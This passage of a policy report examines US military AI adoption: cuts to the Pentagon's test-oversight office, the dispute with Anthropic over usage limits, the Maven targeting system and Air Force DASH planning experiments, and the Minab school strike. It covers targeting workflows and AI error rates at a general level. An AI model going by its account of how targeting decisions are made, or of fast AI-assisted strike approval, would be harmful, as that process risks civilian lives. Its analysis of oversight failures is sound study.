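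CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report published ten months before the strategy, also puts much of the effort before the final test. It proposes that programme offices consult testers and operators from the start and keep revising the measures of performance with them. It recommends that the department supply common simulation tools, so that programmes need not build their own, and turn its Responsible AI principles into measurable figures. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers can otherwise overlook "hidden AI". The report also recommends adapting the safety rules for test ranges, since crashing an uncrewed aircraft does not endanger a pilot. This would make some tests faster without making them less informative.

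CNAS proposes placing operators with developers early on, which suits software that a company builds for the military. The proposal is less useful for a commercial model, which is already finished when it reaches the department. Operators can still shape the software around the model, for example by having it show the page that each warning is based on.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The armed services run most operational tests, and DOT&E checks whether the tests are adequate. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It allowed seven days to send layoff notices and end contractor support. According to the order, an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

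Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) put the testing office's workforce at 94 before the cut. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO's finding that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. That drop looks steeper than the halving Defense One reported because it counts posts, including any that were vacant, and leaves out military staff.

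The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but the cuts do not explain the whole drop. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with fewer programmes, the load rose from about two per authorised civilian post to nearly six.

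DOT&E staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months after a support contract stopped. They said the cuts made it more likely that units would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. Instructors could not then build exercises around those faults. According to Senator Warren's office, the department had also removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the DOT&E website by 31 July 2026.

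Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible if a service tests honestly and acts on what it finds, but the Army failed to do so with Patriot. DOT&E existed then too, so a larger office does not guarantee that such failures are caught, but a smaller one is less likely to notice them.

Fast programmes may get the least attention. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, a quick path for prototypes and early fielding. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

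### Who sets the limits

The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was over who may restrict a model's use. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's Claude was for some time the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks. US forces used it in the war with Iran. Anthropic insisted on being able to rule out Claude's use for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge halted that designation and wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*).

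The government has a strong argument that commanders and elected officials, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Kane and Chaudhry largely accept it. A commander also cannot base plans on software that a supplier might switch off. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including that suppliers must not be able to block the use of a system that troops depend on.

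But a supplier's limits can also protect users from a model's weaknesses. The company usually knows more than its customer about how the model fails, and can refuse uses for which it thinks the model is too unreliable. "Any lawful use" wording removes its ability to refuse. The law of war sets no minimum accuracy score for a model that reads target files, so a lawful use can still be a bad idea. Once the department alone decides what a model is for, it needs its own evidence of what the model can do. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the department now has a reason to prefer suppliers with the fewest restrictions but lacks the means to check their products.

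The department could keep the final decision on every lawful use and still write contracts that require each supplier to provide a model card listing the tasks the supplier considers the model unfit for. Testers could start with those tasks when the 30 days begin.

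## Building tools with their users: Maven and the Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting software over years of exercises in which soldiers and engineers worked side by side. In 2025 the Air Force began trying a much faster version of this approach, giving companies two weeks to write planning tools next to the crews who would use them. Officials report large gains in speed from both projects but have said much less about how many of the software's mistakes the users catch.

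### From a satellite image to a strike

The corps's software, the Maven Smart System, came out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps used the system to direct artillery, missiles and air strikes.

Suppose a satellite photographs an enemy howitzer at the edge of a wood. Maven combines the image with data from other sensors, such as drone video and radar. Users choose which recognition algorithms to run, and the algorithms highlight possible military equipment. An intelligence analyst reviews the highlighted images and decides whether the object is a howitzer. If it is, staff determine its location, check that it is a lawful target and decide how urgent it is compared with other targets. A decision-maker selects it, and the software sends the request up the chain of command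 for approval. A unit then fires, and analysts study new images to see what it hit.

People therefore decide what the object is, whether to attack it and whether to approve the attack, but each decision starts from what the algorithms highlighted. If the algorithms don't highlight a tent full of refugees behind the wood, the analyst may not look there, and the people who approve the strike are even less likely to.

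Maven also shows users different information depending on their role and security clearance. This let NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise without seeing everything the Americans saw. But a person approving a strike who can't open the original image could be left with only a symbol and a label, much as the Patriot crews were.

In the older process, staff passed requests along by hand, and the soldiers who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite data, so a mistyped coordinate or an outdated report could also lead to a bad strike.

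### Ninety days at a time

The corps improved Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work, set goals for each 90-day cycle. Companies wrote software to meet them, and the corps tested it in the next exercise. At least 21 companies took part, and sometimes two of them tried different approaches to the same task. The programme hired another firm to test the results continuously.

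Engineers from the suppliers sat beside soldiers and marines during the exercises, taught them to use the system and noted which features annoyed them. Some also went with the corps on deployments abroad. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, which is an example of calibrated reliance. Some of these soldiers had initially thought the software was useless.

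The study is good evidence that close contact with developers can help, but it has limits. Probasco interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise, mainly to find out how the corps had managed to build the system. Nobody counted how often operators failed to notice a drop in accuracy.

Suppliers of newer tools often lack this kind of contact. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that companies at a Pentagon conference in September 2025 complained that they struggled to get useful feedback from operational users. The article also describes Donovan, a generative AI tool that guessed at movement times instead of calculating them. An engineer working beside a planner would probably have noticed this on the first day, when the convoy in the exercise arrived hours late.

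Probasco treats the freedom to change direction as a strength, but officials told GAO that Maven's loose requirements had made it hard to hold suppliers to account. Both views make sense, because O'Callaghan could see every three months whether a company's software worked, while an auditor in Washington had no written standard to compare it with. Better records would have helped the auditor without slowing O'Callaghan down. The Pentagon's inspector general made much the same point in 2022, praising how the team managed its contracts but asking it to document its processes.

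General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by development milestones. This kept the companies working on something soldiers cared about, though a measure of efficiency can miss wrong targets unless someone counts them separately. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, was less enthusiastic than Kurilla and gave Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

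### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco writes that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps' cell had about 20 people, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

The claim has no footnote and does not define performance. Two cells could handle the same number of targets in a day, or take the same time from detection to strike, while one made far more mistakes. The headcounts may also cover different work. The 20 people sat in the corps's cell, but the 2,000 may include everyone who supported the Iraq cell. A comparable count for Maven would have to include the engineers who kept it running and any analysts who helped from elsewhere. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, where the organisers know where the targets are and no civilians are at risk.

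Maven probably still saves a lot of labor. Even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of ten, one person with Maven would do the work of ten without it.

How the Army uses that saving matters more for oversight than the exact ratio. Its leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if an analyst and a commander both had to review each one. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Many dismissals would need only a glance, leaving more time for the hard cases, but the Army would have to protect that time if it wants careful decisions.

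### How well Maven recognised a tank

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in bad conditions. Software that is less accurate than the analysts can still be useful if there are too few analysts.

Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly among 1,000 images, and analysts who recognise 84% of the tanks they see have time to search only 100 images. They would see ten tanks and find about eight. If Maven searched every image and highlighted 60 tanks, and the analysts had time to check all the highlights, they would find about 50. In bad conditions, with Maven highlighting only 30% of the tanks, they would still find about 25. But analysts with time to search every image would find 84 without Maven, so a unit with few images and many analysts could do worse by looking only at what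 Maven highlights.

The 2024 figures do not show how often the analysts or Maven mistook something else for a tank, which matters more to civilians. They are also almost three years old, and image recognition has improved since. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones, so 60% is not a reliable figure for Maven's accuracy today. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has decided to make Maven a formal programme of record. US forces have also used the system in the campaign against Iran. A system with that status ought to have current accuracy figures, broken down by type of target and weather, that at least Congress can see.

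### Three rounds of DASH

In each round of the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, several companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The battle managers work through simulated combat with and without the new tools so that the results can be compared.

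The April 2025 round concerned which actions were possible and permissible, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that American and Canadian crews first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the prototypes. Because the run with AI came second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold increase in speed.

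In July, the tools had to rank the weapons available to hit a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulations in which developers often sat beside the crews and revised their code. The scenarios included ships, missile defences and satellites, so the crews had to consider weapons from outside the Air Force. The final runs set crews without AI against crews with it.

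The third round, in September, required whole courses of action, which are plans that combine the main attack with support such as refuelling and jamming. British crews joined the Americans and Canadians. The results that drew the most attention, which Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, were that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

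| Round in 2025 | Speed | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Crews decided seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions | Software made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2, July, according to Major General Robert Claude | About 8 seconds for AI, 16 minutes for people | 10 from AI, 3 from people | Some AI options would not work |
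| DASH 2, July, according to Colonel John Ohlund | AI was 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Software made about as many errors as people; one tool was right about 70% of the time |
| DASH 3, September | Under a minute for AI, about 19 minutes for people | No ratio given | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

The two officers' figures for DASH 2 are hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that General Claude's figures would make the software 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option. Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of the experiments, said it was 16 times faster. General Claude may have been describing the software alone, while Ohlund included the time a crew took to use it. If so, Ohlund's figure would be much more useful to a commander, who has to wait for the whole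 decision.

### Why officials disagreed about workable plans

General Claude warned reporters after DASH 2 that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Ohlund stressed that the software's error rate was similar to people's. Both statements can be true if people also made many errors, as they did in DASH 3, when more than half of their plans failed. A tool that is right 70% of the time gives three bad recommendations in ten. A general imagining the tool in combat may find that rate alarming, while a colonel may find it encouraging because he is comparing the tool with a tired crew.

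The 97% in DASH 3 describes only the best of the tools tested, so it doesn't show that the tools in general had improved from 70%. The task and the preparation had also changed. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the winning company had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing material so that its software could read it. A model that has to read a headquarters' messy spreadsheets in wartime may do worse.

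The people also worked at a disadvantage. Both they and the software received about 20 pages of documents, and under time pressure the people forgot or misremembered some of what they had read. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews used unclassified imitations of their normal systems and data. So 48% is a poor estimate of how well an experienced crew would plan an ordinary air strike. Ohlund volunteered most of these caveats and added that none of the tools was ready for operational use. But crews also face unfamiliar problems in real wars, and the experiment suggests that software can help with those.

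Weather further complicates the comparison. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports General Claude's example of a bad DASH 2 option, an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. A tool could therefore have scored 97% without accounting for cloud when proposing infrared-guided weapons. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in that round, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail if it uses a real weapon in the wrong weather.

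It is also unclear exactly who decided that a plan was workable. The official account of DASH 1 credits an "assessment team" without naming its members. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the team Ohlund now directs ran the experiments, announced the results and had created the model of military decisions the tools drew on. Its officers had an interest in good results. An Air Force account of DASH 2 says that the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit that studies how people work, collected the data on performance and workload. That is reassuring, though the wing was a partner in the experiment.

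The Air Force could settle most of these doubts with little effort. The existing accounts do not say whether the judges knew where each plan came from, so the Air Force could have experienced battle managers from another unit score a mix of human and software plans with the labels removed. It could then publish the scoring criteria and every tool's scores, without naming the companies.

More seriously, the DASH 3 figures compare the software's plans with people's plans, although the experiment was supposed to be about teams. If a tool gives a crew ten options and seven are workable, a crew that chose at random would pick a bad plan 30% of the time, while a discerning crew would almost never do so. The Air Force probably has some data on team performance. In its call for bids for the round on courses of action, listed on BidNet Direct, it asked how accurate the combined team's decisions would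 be, how many decisions the team would miss and how confident the operator would feel. The published DASH 3 results do not include those figures.

### Chaining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment that combined software tools from different companies to identify objects, match weapons and other capabilities to them, and generate courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a task that had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now left time for five or more others. This was one officer's estimate, made after the crew had practiced for another week and before analysis of the data was finished.

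Chaining tools adds the risk that a later tool will build a sensible plan on an earlier one's mistake. If the software marks a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, the next tool may choose a weapon suited to destroying a missile launcher. The chance of an error also grows with each step. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13, and each step was right 97% of the time independently of the others, only about 67% of plans would be right throughout. People could catch some errors by checking between steps, but that would use up part of the time saved.

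Another DASH round in July 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew and gave them problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for DASH, as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' mental resources. The official account gives no figures for workload or workable plans.

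### How people and software share the work

In human-machine teaming, people and a system share a task and keep track of what each other is doing. *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a US National Academies report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, drew on decades of research showing that people misunderstand what an automated system is doing, notice its failures late, repeat its mistakes and lose practice at working without it. The report predicted that AI would need human partners for the foreseeable future, partly because it performed poorly in new situations. In DASH 3, the best tool handled an unfamiliar scenario better than the crews did, though only after its developers had prepared the data. That result weakens the argument about new situations, but people still have the problems with automation that the report described.

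A team has to know who is checking what. With the infrared weapon, the developers might have assumed that the crew would consider cloud, while the crew assumed that the software had done so. If the tool had listed the factors it ignored, a battle manager could have checked the weather in a few seconds. Without such a list, the battle manager would have to check everything. Experts in *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) who received an AI plan without an explanation likewise had to work through the entire problem in their heads to validate it, and they complained of having "total responsibility, but no control". The paper was promoting its own alternative design, so its comparisons deserve caution, but the complaint is plausible.

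Explanations can help people follow what a system is doing. In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and one airman said the ranked list and the reasons made the work easier. Battle managers also became more confident when they saw the reasons. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound, and a fluent explanation of a bad choice could make a crew less likely to object. To measure that effect, testers would have to give crews some wrong recommendations with plausible reasons.

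Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* keeping the software's tasks narrow, so that operators still have a fair idea of what the result should look like and can second-guess it. This is sensible, but it conflicts with what the Air Force most wants from AI. The software offers the biggest gains on problems that cross air, sea, space and cyberspace, the problems battle managers know least about. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger admitted after DASH 2 to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Such an operator can benefit from a suggestion to use a satellite but still be unable to tell whether it will be overhead in time.

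One answer is to include people who know the other services' equipment, as the 2026 experiments did by adding Space Force personnel to the crews. Another is to train crews on that equipment, which would take longer but would probably improve their own plans too. Recognising a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, so crews might catch more errors than their 48% would indicate. The Air Force could test this by measuring how many errors they catch.

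Software that takes over part of a job can also add work, because a tool that finds options in seconds gives people more options to check and commanders a reason to assign more tasks. If Captain Sochia's crew now handles six tasks in an hour instead of one, each task gets about ten minutes. That may be plenty if the software searches well, but the crew is no longer using the time saved to examine any one decision more closely. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators thought they could manage 7.5 drones on average with an AI adviser and 6.8 without it. The adviser also gave them extra tasks, and these estimates don't show how many drones the operators could control safely.

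Loss of skill is harder to see in a two-week experiment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Nguyen had learned the job without these tools and could recognise what was missing. A lieutenant who starts every plan from the software's draft may not learn to do that. Units could guard against this by regularly running an exercise without AI, as DASH did. If a crew's unaided plans got worse from year to year, its commander would know that the crew was losing the ability to check the software as well as to work without it.

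Taking over from failed software is hardest where it has saved the most labour. If 20 people with Maven really do the work of 2,000, they cannot keep up that pace by hand when an enemy jams the network or an update breaks the recognition algorithms. They would have to attack far fewer targets, and they should practise deciding which ones to drop. A battle manager with six tasks open would also need to know how far the software had got with each. Otherwise the crew might order a second strike on a target it had already hit, or send an aircraft without the refuelling the plan assumed.

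People can also take over when they should not. The War Zone mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would endanger the aircraft. If the assistant was sound, this was algorithm aversion. A pilot who has practised with the assistant both when it works and when it fails has a better basis than a hunch for deciding whether to switch it off.

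### Should AI only generate options?

Many officers would solve these problems by letting software generate options and leaving the choice to a person. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human would always make the final decision. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, similarly wants AI to improve human decisions in planning without replacing them. With this approach, a bad option does no harm until someone chooses it, and a commander remains answerable for the result. Software can also suggest things that people would not have considered. For example, Mucheberger was used to sending a surveillance aircraft to investigate something, and the exercise showed that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

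But when a person chooses from a list, someone or something else has already selected the options. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew with three minutes for each problem cannot read 300 options. It will look at the top few, so its choice depends largely on how the software ranks them. If the software ranks a quick strike above waiting for a better image, the commander may reject the target but is less likely to think of waiting.

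In Ohlund's description of where the Air Force is heading, a person "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while a person "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and prioritised, and then makes "some final decisions". Officials can call both arrangements option generation, although the second leaves the person much less to decide.

The evidence on how strongly options steer people is mixed. The drone operators followed most of their adviser's recommendations, which could mean they deferred to it or that its advice was good. In the civilian experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people usually kept their own view, but they had formed it before seeing the AI's answer. A crew that opens a ranked list may not have formed a view first.

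Crews could therefore sketch their own plan, or at least write down what a good one must achieve, before they see the software's. The display could show a few options that differ substantially instead of the top five variations on one idea, and always include waiting or doing nothing. Instructors could occasionally put a flawed option at the top of the list and record whether anyone noticed. All of this takes time, which a crew has when it is given an hour to plan a strike on a bridge but not when a missile is two minutes away. When time is that short, the crew will usually take the first option on the list, so the testers need to have checked the ranking beforehand.

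## Human approval of targets: the Minab school strike and Israel's Lavender

Before a US missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, American analysts and officers reportedly had at least four chances to find out that the building was no longer military. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019, and the software for developing targets included warnings that old data needed rechecking. Senior commanders approved the strike anyway. Connecting two databases or making the recheck compulsory would probably have helped more than teaching another officer to distrust AI.

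Israel's Lavender software reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the first published account, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, under a policy that tolerated errors in about one name in ten. The Israeli army denies this account.

### The strike and the death toll

The strike came on the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a Saturday, when Iranian schools are open. One American target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on the same block, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and reports that three missiles hit the compound. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes at least six strikes on the base and another on the school.

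Counts of the dead differ too. Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died. Part of the gap arises because some figures cover everyone and others only children. In March, Human Rights Watch reported matching some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets, in *Iran* (2026). But four months after the strike, the Associated Press found no final accounting, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

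### Four chances to catch the error

The New York Times reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps commanders develop targets, and it labelled the school building as a military target. The newspaper's sources were people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. Nearly everything public about the case comes from unnamed officials like these, and different news organisations may have spoken to the same ones.

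Satellite images show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. The walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt.

The DIA's target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, MIDB's automated replacement is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times, but no one updated its entry.

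The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and Google Earth had shown a play area since 2017. If those dates are right, even the outdated imagery should have shown signs of a school, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), plausibly suggests in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A new wall looks unremarkable inside a site listed in the file as a naval base. Training could have helped if it had made analysts compare images from different years and look for a civilian explanation of each change.

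One analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. CNN's sources gave a similar account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The analyst had already done what a course in scepticism is supposed to teach. Someone who knew exactly how to get an entry corrected might also have telephoned the DIA, but an armed force should not depend on that. It needed a data link between the tool and the database, or a rule that an analyst who finds a school at a listed target must get confirmation that the entry has been changed.

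Three sources told CNN that, as the war approached, senior commanders bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to verify old intelligence again. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Analysts had not finished the updates when the strikes began. Common Dreams, summarising the same report, writes that senior officials received messages about the problem, so the warnings were probably not easy to miss.

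A commander could easily start to ignore these alerts, as with any alarm that is usually false. If 400 of the first day's targets rested on old data and one of them had become a school, 399 of the alerts would be false. An alert based only on the data's age cannot show which target is wrong, and training the commander to question AI recommendations would not help identify it.

With a compulsory recheck, the commander would not have to guess. The software could block any fixed target with old data until an analyst had compared recent images and recorded the result. In an invented example, 400 rechecks at half an hour each would take 200 hours, or one ten-hour day for 20 analysts. Some sites would take much longer, but checking only the targets a commander intends to strike is still far less work than updating a whole database. A named senior officer could override the rule for a missile launcher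 about to fire. A building will still be there the next day, although waiting could make it harder for the attacker to surprise the people and ships around it.

Human Rights Watch notes that the law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the group had concluded by March that US forces had not done so. CNN's later report strengthens that conclusion, because commanders who have been told to recheck a target cannot easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

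Officers had one more chance to catch a mistake, during final review and approval. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Central Command is responsible for checking what it receives. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have sent anything odd for analysis by computer vision software. It is unclear whether anyone requested that analysis, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

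With so many people responsible, each could assume that somebody else had checked. That happened in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

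The Pentagon seems to have had a similar shortage of people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to do the work. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. More trained target analysts would have helped at almost every stage, mainly by doing the checks rather than by being more suspicious of software.

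### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, according to Air Force Times, which cites The Washington Post. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent deciding on each target, because many targets can be considered at the same time.

The average time available to check each target is the total hours reviewers work divided by the number of targets. If 50 people each worked 20 hours over the two days before the attack, they would have an hour for each of 1,000 targets, while five people working the same hours would have six minutes. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens and even hundreds of analysts working with military commands, but not how many were checking targets in Iran.

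Much of the work on a fixed target also happens long before a war. Central Command's list grew over decades, and military lawyers scrutinised it. The Minab base was almost certainly on that list, so the school did not become a target through an 86-second decision on 28 February. The 86-second limit would apply only to a commander who approved all 1,000 targets one at a time over the full 24 hours of that day. A commander who approved them in batches beforehand could have spent more time on each, or much less.

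Official statements give the scale of the campaign but not how much time there was to review targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also writes that synchronising targeting now takes hours instead of weeks. These are presumably different parts of the process, but Stanley does not specify which part takes seconds. The speed may be of little concern if that part is the search for a suitable aircraft and bomb, but it is a serious concern if it includes deciding that a building is military.

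Speed probably matters more for targets that come up during the fighting. Klare describes Maven and Anthropic's Claude reviewing damage reports and producing new target lists within minutes. A lorry or a house on such a list has not been through years of review, so staff have to fit every check between its listing and the strike.

### People, stale data or AI

Officials mostly blame people and old data for the Minab strike. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and considered it a kind of human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military uses AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, whereas people had selected the Minab base well in advance.

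Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software that compares target lists with public maps and sends any conflict to a person. A warning from such software would have been much more useful than one about the age of the data, because it could have identified this particular building. But an enemy could list a barracks as a school to protect it, so the software should trigger a check rather than remove the target by itself.

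Critics doubt that people can check targets as fast as the software produces them. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. Both accounts of the list could be true, since software can reorder targets from a human-made database.

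The extent of AI involvement is uncertain. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times attributes only hundreds of coordinates to the software and gives 1,000 as the number of targets US forces hit. It also reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If Claude drafted the justification for the school strike from the DIA's record, a lawyer may have read a fluent argument that repeated the database's mistake and treated the school as a naval facility.

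The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that using old data in such a platform would be a configuration failure, because planners choose the datasets and the software can flag old ones and prompt further checks. If CNN's sources are right, at least one of the Pentagon's systems did flag the old data, and the main failure was letting commanders proceed without a recheck.

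The officials better explain where the error came from, since a person could have made the same mistake with a paper list, as the CIA did in 1999. The critics have a good argument about why nobody caught it. Faster planning software let Central Command attack more places on the first day, and somebody had to verify each one. The command apparently did not have enough people to do so by the date it had chosen. It could have started later, struck fewer targets or brought in more analysts. Those decisions belonged to senior commanders, and even an operator with excellent judgement about AI could not have made them.

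### What the Pentagon has made public

By mid-July, the Pentagon had confirmed that it was investigating but had released no findings. Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which examines what a strike hit, and those stages indicated that the United States was responsible. In a third stage, DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official told Cohen that the Pentagon intended a separate investigation to replace this stage.

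A general from outside Central Command conducted that investigation and submitted an initial report in April, which Central Command then held on to. The official said this was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. That is believable given the state of the database, but it does not explain why Congress could not see the report in the meantime. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and on 13 July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). When Fox News asked President Trump about releasing them, he replied, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

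The secrecy may also have made later strikes more dangerous. Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, although commanders still attacking targets in Iran could have used it. Patriot units in Kuwait similarly did not receive a warning about false missile tracks in 2003.

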